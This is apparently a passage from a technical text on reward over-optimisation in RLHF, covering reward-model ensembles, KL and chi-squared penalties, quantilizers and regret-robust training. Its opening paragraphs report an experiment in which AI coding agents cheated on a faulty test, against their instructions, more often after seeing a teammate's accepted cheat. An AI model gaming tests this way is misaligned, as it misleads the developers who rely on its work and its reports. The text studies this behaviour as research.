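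*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on released models, with 20,111 AI agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. They could submit honest code, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to satisfy the faulty test, which their instructions forbade. When working alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated. In a later experiment, Vaid told some agents what the proxy was by adding to their instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. This raised the number of agents that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68.

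Seeing others cheat had an even larger effect. When a shared record showed a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents who saw it cheated too. An AI reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record cheated, though nearly all the cheats they saw were labelled "rejected". The models differed widely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. How the models rank may depend on the setting, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

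None of these agents was trained during the experiments, so how far a policy pursues a proxy can evidently depend on its prompt. A developer who measures over-optimisation only on models working alone could therefore miss much of it.

### Scoring with several reward models

If one reward model overrates an answer, another may not. Developers can therefore train several reward models, known as an *ensemble*, and combine their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ of an answer:

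$$\text{mean: } \bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad \text{minimum: } \min_i r_i, \qquad \text{variance rule: } \bar r - \lambda V,$$

where V is the variance of the k scores and λ a coefficient that the developer chooses. The mean has no built-in caution, because one very high score can still raise it. The minimum is safe as long as at least one member does not overrate the answer. The variance rule lowers the score of answers on which the members disagree.

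Scoring each answer by its lowest reward across the k reward models is more cautious than solving the robust counterpart with those models as the uncertainty set. Suppose one model scores two answers 1 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 1. The minimum is 0 for both answers, so every policy scores 0. But a policy that gives each answer half the time averages 0.5 under either model. The minimum rule allows a different model to be correct about each answer, much as Soyster's interval model allows every coefficient to take its worst value at once.

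Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's set-up with ensembles of five reward models, and in some runs mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the minimum and variance rules did not over-optimise, but the mean did when labels were noisy. All three achieved a higher final gold reward than a single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and variance rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, to prevent it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

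*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reached a more cautious conclusion using preferences from real people. The study trained 25 reward models per task and model size, starting from five separately pretrained language models. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary answers, but their scores diverged once a policy had been optimised against one of them. Given 16 answers, two reward models built on different pretrained models gave their top scores to different answers more than half the time. Reward models built on the same pretrained model shared more of their errors, so ensembles with different pretraining worked better than those that, like Coste and colleagues', varied only the last stage of training.

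Eisenstein and colleagues also found the minimum inferior to the other rules. The minimum must be defined with care, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change how it compares answers. If one model scores every answer 5 points lower than the others, the minimum is always that model's score. They solved this by training each model to keep the average of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

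### One formula for three rules

Developers who use an ensemble have to choose a rule and perhaps a value for λ. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from a single problem. Treat an answer's reward as a random quantity with distribution p, which for an ensemble gives each member's score a probability of 1/k. As in the penalised stock problem, an imaginary adversary can replace p with a worse distribution Q at a cost:

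$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{ E_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) \big\}.$$

The solution follows the same steps as the best policy, with the sign of the reward reversed. Let $Q_\beta$ be proportional to $p\,e^{-r/\beta}$. Then for any Q,

$$E_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) = -\beta\log E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_\beta),$$

and the smallest value, at $Q = Q_\beta$, is

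$$\tilde r = -\beta\log E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

When β is very large, the adversary can hardly move, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, the lowest score dominates the average inside the logarithm, and the formula gives the minimum. In between, expanding the logarithm gives

$$\tilde r \approx \bar r - \frac{V}{2\beta},$$

which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). The penalised stock problem led to the same expression, with δ in place of 1/β. The approximation is exact if p is normal.

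Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary and for the KL penalty on the policy. They acknowledge that this is a convenience, since the two coefficients do different jobs. On its own, each reward model would multiply an answer's probability by $e^{r_i/\beta}$. Averaging the scores multiplies it by the geometric mean of these factors. With this shared β, the new formula multiplies it by their harmonic mean, which is far more sensitive to a low value.

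Suppose eight reward models give an answer a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. The mean is 1.2 and the minimum is −2. The other rules depend on β:

| β | Formula | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

At β = 4 the two nearly agree. At β = 1 the variance rule gives too high a value, because the variance does not reflect that the unusual scores are all low. At β = 0.25 the variance rule gives −3.92, which is below every score in the ensemble, so no weighting of the ten models could produce it. (The variance in the table uses a divisor of ten, as in Coste and colleagues. A divisor of nine, as in Hahami and colleagues, gives −4.49.) The formula's value cannot fall below the lowest score. For small β it is close to that score plus β times the logarithm of k/m, where m is the number of models that gave the lowest score. When two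 of the ten models gave it, the second term is 1.6β.

Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score and a few models give little information about the shape of the distribution. That advice seems doubtful when β is small and the models split into two groups, as they do here.

### Ensembles and the three answers

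Suppose these ten models are scoring the overrated answer from the earlier example, and all of them score the other two answers correctly. At β = 0.25, the rules lead to these policies:

| Rule | Score of the overrated answer | Its probability | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the eight models alone | 2 | 66% | 0.317 |
| Mean | 1.2 | 7% | 0.871 |
| Formula | −1.60 | about 0 | 0.940 |
| Minimum | −2 | about 0 | 0.940 |

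Averaging only delays the over-optimisation. It cuts the overrated answer's lead over the good one from 1 to 0.2, so the same damage occurs at a β one-fifth as large. At β = 0.05, the true average under the mean rule falls back to 0.31. With the formula or the minimum, lowering β from 1 to 0.25 now raises the true average, because the only remaining effect is to favour the good answer over the mediocre one.

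If the developer's original proxy was one of the eight models that scored the rare answer 2, the price of robustness at β = 0.25 is 0.70, the drop in that model's average score from 1.642 to 0.940. The true average rises by 0.62. But the two models that scored the answer differently could be wrong. If the rare answer is really worth 2, perhaps because it is unusual and excellent, the proxy was right and protection lowers the true average by the full 0.70.

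The ensemble helps only if at least one member gives the bad answer a low score. Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors that all their reward models shared. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding members removes independent errors but makes the ensemble converge on any bias the members share. In the example, if all ten models score the worthless answer 2, the mean, the minimum, the variance rule and the formula all give 2, and the true average at β = 0.25 is again 0.317.

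## Keeping a trained model close to a reference: KL penalties and quantilizers

Developers with only one reward model can also protect against its errors by keeping the trained policy close to the reference policy, usually with a KL penalty. The reward model was trained on answers like those the reference policy gives, so it is probably most accurate on them.

### The adversary behind the KL penalty

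Let Δ(y) be the amount by which an answer's true reward falls short of its score r(y). It is negative if the reward model underrates the answer. For any policy π and any Δ,

$$E_\pi[\Delta] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)} \;\le\; \beta\log\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}.$$

The inequality holds because an average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. Now imagine an adversary who may choose any reductions that satisfy

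$$\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{\Delta(y)/\beta} \le 1.$$

The right-hand side is then zero or less, so the adversary can lower the policy's average by at most β KL(π‖π0). The choice Δ = β log(π/π0) achieves exactly that, and it satisfies the constraint because the probabilities in π add up to 1. Therefore

$$E_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \min_{\Delta}\; E_\pi[r-\Delta],$$

where the minimum covers all the permitted reductions. These are the same for every policy, so they define an ordinary uncertainty set, and a developer who maximises the penalised score is solving a robust counterpart. A larger β gives a larger set.

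Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved a general version that covers many other penalties, including the common bonus for varied behaviour. They also showed that the penalised policy is optimal, in the ordinary sense and without any penalty, for the worst-case reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out the permitted reductions for the KL penalty and a wider family of divergences. (They write the weight on the penalty as 1/β, so their constraint contains βΔ instead of Δ/β.)

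### What the guarantee is worth

In the example with three answers, the reward model gives a worthless answer the highest score. At β = 1, the adversary's best reductions against the trained policy are:

| Answer | Score | Adversary's reduction | Worst-case reward | Actual reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.17 | 0.8275 | 0 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | −0.33 | 0.8275 | 0 |
| Worthless but overrated | 2 | 1.17 | 0.8275 | 2 |

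All three answers have the same worst-case reward. If one had a higher worst-case reward, the policy could do better by giving that answer more often.

The guarantee of 0.8275 does not apply here, because the actual reductions are outside the set. Their sum in the constraint is 0.98 + 0.02e², or about 1.13. No choice of β would bring them inside. Every member of the set has an average reduction of zero or less under the reference policy, so the adversary can lower some scores only by raising others. The actual reductions have a positive average, because the reward model overrates one answer and underrates none.

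This is partly a matter of bookkeeping, since only the differences between scores matter. Subtracting 0.12, the logarithm of 1.13, from all three reductions brings them just inside the set. The guarantee then has to fall by the same 0.12, to 0.707. In general, the policy's true average is at least

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\log\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{\Delta(y)/\beta},$$

where β log Z is the highest penalised score and Δ the actual reductions.

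The trained policy really earns 0.759 and the reference policy 0.735. Training therefore helped, but a developer who had only the guarantee of 0.707 could not tell. For a large β, expanding both logarithms shows that the guarantee exceeds the reference policy's true average by about

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r) - \mathrm{Var}(\Delta)}{2\beta},$$

with both variances taken under the reference policy. The guarantee can thus certify an improvement if the scores vary more than their errors do, which is just true here (0.092 against 0.078). At β = 4 it is 0.7353, a certified gain of 0.0003. The policy's actual gain is 0.010, less than half of what it gains at β = 1. The calculation also requires the actual errors, which a developer could at best bound.

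### Quantilizers

A KL penalty does not directly limit how much more often the policy can give a particular answer. In the example, training at β = 0.25 makes the worthless answer 33 times as likely. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method with a fixed limit, the *quantilizer*, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantilizer ranks actions by proxy utility, takes the top fraction q of a trusted distribution, and picks from it at random. The trusted distribution might describe how likely a person is to take each action. With q = 1 the quantilizer imitates that person, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser over the actions the person might take.

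Write π0 for the trusted distribution and π for the quantilizer's. Sampling from the top fraction multiplies the probability of each action there by at most 1/q. Let h(a) ≥ 0 be any harm that the proxy leaves out. Then

$$E_\pi[h] = \sum_a \pi(a)h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_0(a)h(a) = \frac{1}{q}E_{\pi_0}[h].$$

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected harm at most ten times that of the trusted distribution. This bound holds for every harm function, so we can use it without knowing what the harm is.

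Taylor also proved that no other method with this guarantee has higher expected utility. If only one action is harmful, its probability can rise by a factor of at most 1/q under the guarantee. Any action could be the harmful one, so this limit applies to all of them. A quantilizer maximises expected utility within these limits by giving the best action as much probability as allowed, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

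Suppose that a human planner is equally likely to propose any of 1,000 plans, whose proxy utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and that the planner's expected harm is 0.5.

| q | Average utility | Limit on expected harm | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 500 | −400 |

At q = 0.1 the price of robustness is 5. If a single plan causes all the harm (500 units) and has the highest proxy utility, a maximiser would choose it and score −400, while the quantilizer would average 90. If the harmful plan has a low proxy utility, a maximiser would score 100, and the quantilizer would give up 5 without preventing any harm.

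Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. It raises an answer's probability by a factor of at most n, because an answer can be chosen only if it is among the n draws. With the same limit on this factor, a quantilizer gets more utility. The best of ten random plans has an average utility of about 91, compared with 95 for a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

### Where the trust comes from

The guaranteed value in the table peaks at q = 0.1 only because the planner's expected harm is 0.5. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, questions how anyone would estimate this number and where a trusted distribution would come from. Someone who tunes q by watching the proxy will see it rise from 95 to 99.5 to 100 while the upper limit on harm grows tenfold at each step, and the failure may come suddenly.

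According to MIRI's summary, Taylor found that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The trusted distribution may then cause a lot of harm that its benefits happen to offset, and a quantilizer can multiply the harm without keeping the benefits.

Quantilizers also do badly in repeated decisions. Applying q = 0.1 separately to each of 100 words could make a particular answer 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely as under the trusted distribution, while applying it once to whole answers makes none more than 10 times as likely. If the harms of separate decisions add up, the total expected harm is still at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution. The danger comes from harms that depend on a particular combination of choices, each of which looks ordinary.

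Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, treats the method as a robust optimisation problem. The true reward is the proxy plus an unknown part, and the demonstrations must be adequate, meaning that the average of the unknown part over them is at least −k. The best strategy depends on what else the uncertainty set allows:

| Unknown part of the reward | Strategy with the best guarantee |
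|---|---|
| Limited above, unlimited below | A quantilizer |
| Limited below, unlimited above | Pure optimisation or pure imitation |
| Unlimited in both directions | Pure imitation |

In the third case, some demonstrated actions can be far better than the proxy indicates. Their hidden benefits can offset enormous hidden losses from other actions, so the average over the demonstrations still looks adequate. Any departure from the demonstrated proportions can then leave losses that the benefits no longer offset.

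Carey's experiments only partly follow the theory. He trained quantilizers on human play in three computer games with flawed proxy rewards. In one, the proxy rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, and the optimiser learned to fall over. Quantilizers beat pure optimisation on the true reward in all three games, but they clearly beat pure imitation only in the hopping game, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to one of those two, a pinball game. The quantilizers were neural networks imitating a few hundred or a few thousand recorded games, so they only approximated the distribution in the proof.

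*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) uses a similar rule for an agent that observes false rewards in some states. The agent picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and stays there. Suppose a share f of all states is corrupt and at least a share 1 − δ looks good enough to choose. Then at most f/(1 − δ) of the eligible states are corrupt, so the average true reward is at least

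$$\delta\Big(1 - \frac{f}{1-\delta}\Big).$$

The lower bound on the agent's expected true reward is highest at δ = 1 − √f, where f is the fraction of states that are corrupt. The bound is then (1 − √f)². If 1% of states are corrupt, the agent should set δ to 0.9 and can expect a true reward of at least 0.81. An agent that chose the highest observed reward might get no true reward.

### Heavy-tailed errors

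The guarantee for the KL penalty contains the average of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ under the reference policy. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-st}$ with s > 0. When the reward model's overestimates are heavy-tailed, the average is infinite for every β, so the guarantee gives no bound.

The loss is more than a technicality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has an average score as high as anyone likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as anyone likes. The construction is simple. Choose a high threshold t, and raise the total probability of answers that score above t to c/t, keeping their relative proportions. These answers contribute at least (c/t) × t = c to the average score. The KL divergence is roughly

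$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{P(r>t)},$$

where P(r > t) is the original probability of such a score. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the whole expression shrinks to zero. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, so the divergence stays near c.

For c = 10, the figures are as follows. The heavy tail is $P(r>t) = t^{-3}$ and the light one is $e^{-t}$.

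| Threshold t | New probability of a score above t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The average score rises by about 15 with the heavy tail and 10 with the light one. At β = 1, the first policy gains 15 with a penalty of only 0.0003. If every answer is truly worth between 0 and 1, changing 0.001% of the answers can hardly affect the true average. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which the proxy score rises enormously but the true value is no higher than before training.

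Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous if they are also independent of true value. If the score is true value plus error, $r = v + \varepsilon$, then the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the product of $e^{v/\beta}$ and $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$, and independence makes the error's factor cancel when we calculate the policy's average true value. For any β at which the averages involved are finite, that average is therefore the same as it would be with a perfect reward model. Kwa and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, if true values have no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as β approaches zero.

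They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, built on language models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed. For random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores were roughly normal, but it was unclear whether the larger model's were heavy-tailed. An automated search for high-scoring strings found none that a policy could use to gain much reward at a small KL divergence. Using the best string 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.

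This is encouraging, but it covers two models, and no search can rule out a rare string with an enormous score. It also leaves a puzzle. If errors are light-tailed, why did the gold reward fall in the experiments by Gao and colleagues? Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true value. In one of their examples, true values are normal with standard deviation 1. The scores are exact except for answers worth between −1 and 1, whose scores have a normal error with standard deviation 2. Nearly all very high scores then belong to these ordinary answers, so even extreme selection on the score finds answers worth about 1 at most. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but selection still favours the top of the range, so it should be 1.)

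Training may also fail to find the policies in the theorem, which are only one family among many with high penalised scores. A developer can rule them out by limiting the reward, for example by scoring code only as pass or fail. But a limit can also introduce an error, because a share-trading agent with a bounded reward has no reason to prefer a loss that earns the minimum reward to a far larger one. A bounded reward also does not prevent ordinary over-optimisation, which occurs in the three-answer example even though the scores never exceed 2.

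### Chi-squared penalties

A penalty that grows faster with the ratio w = π/π0 would make it expensive to pick out rare answers. The *chi-squared divergence* is the average squared deviation of this ratio from 1:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = E_{\pi_0}\big[(w-1)^2\big] = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)} - 1.$$

The two heavy-tailed policies in the table above have chi-squared divergences of about 100,000 and 100 million, and the policy with the smaller KL divergence has the larger one.

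The square also gives a guarantee that needs only a variance. If the reward model's errors Δ have mean $\bar\Delta$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\Delta$ under the reference policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$E_\pi[\Delta] - \bar\Delta = E_{\pi_0}\big[(w-1)(\Delta-\bar\Delta)\big] \;\le\; \sigma_\Delta\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

The true gain from training is therefore at least the proxy gain minus $\sigma_\Delta\sqrt{\chi^2}$. This bound also holds for heavy-tailed errors, as long as their variance is finite.

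More comparisons can also reduce the typical error under the reference policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) build on this in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, where they argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimisation when the comparisons cover only some of the possible answers. They change one line of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, so that it penalises a mixture of the two divergences. The amount of data the modified method needs to match a given policy depends on how well the reference policy's answers cover that particular policy, as measured by 1 + χ². Without this kind of caution, the data generally have to cover every policy the method might consider, including the bad ones.

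Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also arrive at the chi-squared divergence, but from a different starting point. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, and reward hacking as optimisation that leaves the true reward lower than it was under the reference policy. They prove that the proxy reward minus a chi-squared penalty is a lower bound on the true improvement, and that the penalty can be weaker when the correlation is stronger.

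The case of a single answer to a prompt shows why correlation is enough. Maximising the average score minus (β/2)χ² gives

$$\pi(y) = \pi_0(y)\Big(1 + \frac{r(y)-\bar r}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the reference policy's average score, as long as no probability falls below zero. The policy's true average then changes by exactly

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, r^*)}{\beta},$$

where r\* is the true reward and the covariance is again under the reference policy. If the correlation is positive, training helps, however the errors are distributed. Over-optimisation can begin only once some answer's probability has reached zero.

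In the three-answer example the correlation is 0.53, and the formula holds until β falls to 0.275. Over that range the true average keeps rising, from 0.735 to 0.891. At lower β the policy no longer gives the mediocre answer, so it can raise its score only by replacing the good answer with the overrated one. At β = 0.02 it always gives the overrated one.

### The same proxy score, three different policies

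We can compare the three methods by setting each one so that its average proxy score is 1.07. A policy that always gave the overrated answer would score 2 on the proxy, so the price of robustness is 0.93 in every row.

| Method | Largest increase in an answer's probability | Probability of the overrated answer | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty (β = 0.5) | 9.0 times | 18% | 0.709 |
| Chi-squared penalty (β = 0.31) | 4.9 times | 10% | 0.873 |
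| Quantilizer (q = 0.28) | 3.5 times | 7% | 0.930 |

The KL policy still gives the mediocre answer 22% of the time and compensates by giving the overrated answer more often. The quantilizer never gives the mediocre answer. For the same price of robustness, how much true value a method protects depends on which departures from the reference it penalises most.

The ranking depends on the error being too high a score for a rare answer. If the reward model had instead underrated the mediocre answer, which was really worth 2, and scored the other two correctly, the KL policy would average 1.40, the chi-squared policy 1.16 and the quantilizer 1.07. All three would do worse than the reference policy, which would average 1.51, but the KL policy would lose the least.

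Chi-squared penalties limit improvement most when the best answers are rare. Suppose the reference policy gives an excellent answer with probability p, and we want the trained policy to give it every time. The trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is then log(1/p), while its chi-squared divergence is 1/p − 1.

| Original probability of the answer | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
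|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 | 1 |
| 2% | 3.9 | 49 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | about 1,000,000 |

A penalty heavy enough to matter at 2% would make it practically impossible to learn a one-in-a-million solution, such as a correct proof of a hard theorem. A quantilizer has the same problem. To reach that solution reliably, it would need a q of one in a million, and the limit on harm would then be a million times the harm of the trusted distribution. These methods seem best suited to tasks where the reference policy already gives good answers fairly often and the aim is to give them more consistently.

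Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in training a language model on a learned reward. In each case, optimising the proxy alone led to a lower true reward than the reference policy achieved. The chi-squared penalty often achieved a higher true reward than the KL penalty, and its results depended less on the exact coefficient. This lower sensitivity may matter more in practice, because a developer who cannot observe the true reward cannot reliably tune the coefficient.

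Part of the improvement in these tests came from what the penalty measured, rather than from its formula. Penalties in reinforcement learning usually compare the actions two policies take in each situation. But a single unusual action can take an agent into situations the reference policy never reaches, and from then on its actions may look normal. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared how often the two policies visit each situation, which they estimated with an additional neural network. This version beat the reference policy on the true reward in all four settings. In some of them, a penalty on actions alone was hard to tune to prevent reward hacking while still allowing a meaningful improvement.

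## Guarding against the worst reward or the worst regret

A KL penalty guards against a set of reward errors, but the developer never specifies that set. Another approach is to state how wrong the reward model's scores could be and solve the robust counterpart directly. The developer then has to decide whether the worst case means low reward for the policy's answers or high regret, where the policy misses a much better answer. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried both on the same language-model problem. In their experiment, the best method that guarded against regret beat training without protection, while guarding against low rewards did much worse.

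### Value and regret

The robust counterpart maximises a decision's worst-case *value*. The alternative is to minimise its worst-case *regret*, or how far it falls short of the best decision:

$$\min_x \; \max_{f \in U} \; \Big[\max_z f(z) - f(x)\Big].$$

The company has to choose a plan under uncertain prices. Plan A earns 100 at forecast prices, 40 at slump prices and 115 at boom prices. Plan B earns 92, 80 and 95 in the same cases.

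| Regret | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast prices | 0 | 8 |
| Slump | 40 | 0 |
| Boom | 0 | 20 |
| **Largest** | **40** | **20** |

Both rules choose B here. If we add a disaster in which A earns 11 and B earns 10, the worst-case value rule switches to A, which gains 1 in the disaster but gives up 40 in a slump. The regret rule stays with B, because the two plans earn nearly the same in the disaster. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give this as a main reason why infrastructure planners like the regret rule. They also compared the rules on random problems with three decisions, two equally likely scenarios and costs between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under the worst-case value rule and 0.329 under the regret rule. A planner who knew the probabilities could have achieved 0.325.

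*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) credits Savage's *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951) with suggesting the rule of minimising the largest regret. Savage's article reviewed a book by Abraham Wald, who had studied worst-case decisions. Savage called Wald's rule "ultrapessimistic", according to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019).

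Minimax regret has its own awkward property: an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the disaster is left out and the company is also offered a plan D that earns 60 at forecast prices, 20 in a slump and 140 in a boom. D's largest regret is 60, so the company rejects it. But D raises the best result in a boom to 140, which raises B's largest regret to 45. A's is still 40, so the company switches from B to A. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms bidding for a contract could exploit this. *Econometrics For Decision Making* does not consider it a good reason to dismiss minimax regret, since the rule can generally still find a decision that no other option dominates.

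### Why regret is usually hard to compute

To find a plan's largest regret, the planner has to search over the uncertain data and over rival plans at the same time. Suppose each coefficient of a linear objective can differ from its estimate $\bar c_j$ by up to $\delta_j$. Against a rival plan z, the largest regret of plan x is

$$\sum_j \bar c_j (z_j - x_j) + \sum_j \delta_j |z_j - x_j|.$$

The most damaging rival is at a corner of the permitted region, but a linear program can have an enormous number of corners, and the absolute values rule out the usual methods for finding it. *On the complexity of minmax regret linear programming* (Averbakh and Lebedev, 2005) proves that the problem is strongly NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P equals NP. The problem is easy when the data come from a short list of scenarios, because the planner can find the best plan for each scenario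 and then solve one more linear program. Some interval problems are also easy. *Minmax regret linear resource allocation problems* (Averbakh, 2004) gives a fast algorithm for a knapsack whose items can be divided.

A language model answering a single prompt is another easy case. Its policy is a list of probabilities that add up to 1, so the permitted region has one corner for each answer, and the most damaging rival policy puts all its probability on one answer. More generally, Mastin, Jaillet and Chin proved in *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* that if a planner can choose solutions at random, the regret problem can be solved efficiently for interval or scenario data whenever the nominal problem can. Choosing at random can also reduce the largest regret, though by no more than half with interval data.

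### Two problems for one prompt

Let $\hat r_i$ be the proxy score of answer i and $\pi_i$ its probability under the policy. The uncertainty set contains every list of rewards s whose total error is at most δ:

$$\sum_i |s_i - \hat r_i| \le \delta.$$

Wang and colleagues start with a Wasserstein set of reward *distributions*, because users want different things. A policy's average reward depends only on the mean reward of each answer, so their set reduces to this one. They show that the problem splits into a separate problem for each prompt if the model can freely set its answer probabilities for each one. Real models can do this only approximately, since the same parameters produce all their answers.

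For worst-case value, imagine an adversary who lowers the scores. Lowering answer i by 1 lowers the policy's average by $\pi_i$, so the adversary spends the whole budget on the most probable answer. The value-robust developer therefore maximises

$$\sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i - \delta \max_i \pi_i.$$

For worst-case regret, the adversary also picks a rival that always gives some answer i. Raising that answer's reward by 1 raises the rival's average by 1 and the policy's by only $\pi_i$, which widens the gap by $1 - \pi_i$. Lowering a different answer j widens it by $\pi_j$, which is never more than $1 - \pi_i$. The adversary therefore spends everything on raising answer i, and the largest regret is

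$$\max_i \big[\hat r_i + \delta(1-\pi_i)\big] - \sum_j \pi_j \hat r_j.$$

Leaving out the constant δ, the regret-robust developer maximises

$$\sum_j \pi_j \hat r_j - \max_i \,(\hat r_i - \delta \pi_i).$$

The value penalty depends only on how concentrated the policy is, whereas the regret penalty is large when the policy gives little probability to a high-scoring answer.

### Water-filling

Suppose three answers have proxy scores of 3, 2 and 0, and δ = 2. Call $\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i$ the *uncovered score* of answer i. The regret-robust policy follows from these steps:

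1. Put all the probability on the first answer. The uncovered scores are 1, 2 and 0, so the second answer is the main threat.
2. Move a small probability ε from the first answer to the second. The average proxy score falls by ε, but the highest uncovered score falls by 2ε, so the move is worthwhile.
3. Keep going until the first answer's uncovered score, 1 + 2ε, meets the second's, 2 − 2ε. They meet at 1.5, when ε = 0.25.
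4. Stop there, because moving more would raise the first answer's uncovered score. The third answer's is only 0, so it needs no probability.

The value-robust policy is simpler to find because it always divides the probability equally among the top few answers. The worst-case value is 3 − 2 = 1 with one answer, 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 with two and 1.67 − 0.67 = 1 with three, so the developer should split the probability equally between the top two.

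| Policy | Probabilities | Proxy average | Price of robustness | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret-robust | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | 2.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Value-robust | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The value-robust policy has a larger worst-case regret than the nominal one. If the first answer is really worth 5, a policy that gives it only half the time misses out on 1.5.

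Wang and colleagues call the general solution water-filling, because it brings the uncovered scores of all the answers it uses as alternatives down to a common level t. Each answer below the top one gets probability $(\hat r_i - t)/\delta$ if its score is above t and none otherwise, and the top answer gets the rest. As δ grows, the level falls and more answers come into use:

| δ | Regret-robust policy | Value-robust policy |
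|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 4 | (0.63, 0.38, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 10 | (0.47, 0.37, 0.17) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |

The value-robust policy jumps at δ = 1 and δ = 5, while the regret-robust policy changes gradually. Both approach equal probabilities for all answers as δ becomes very large.

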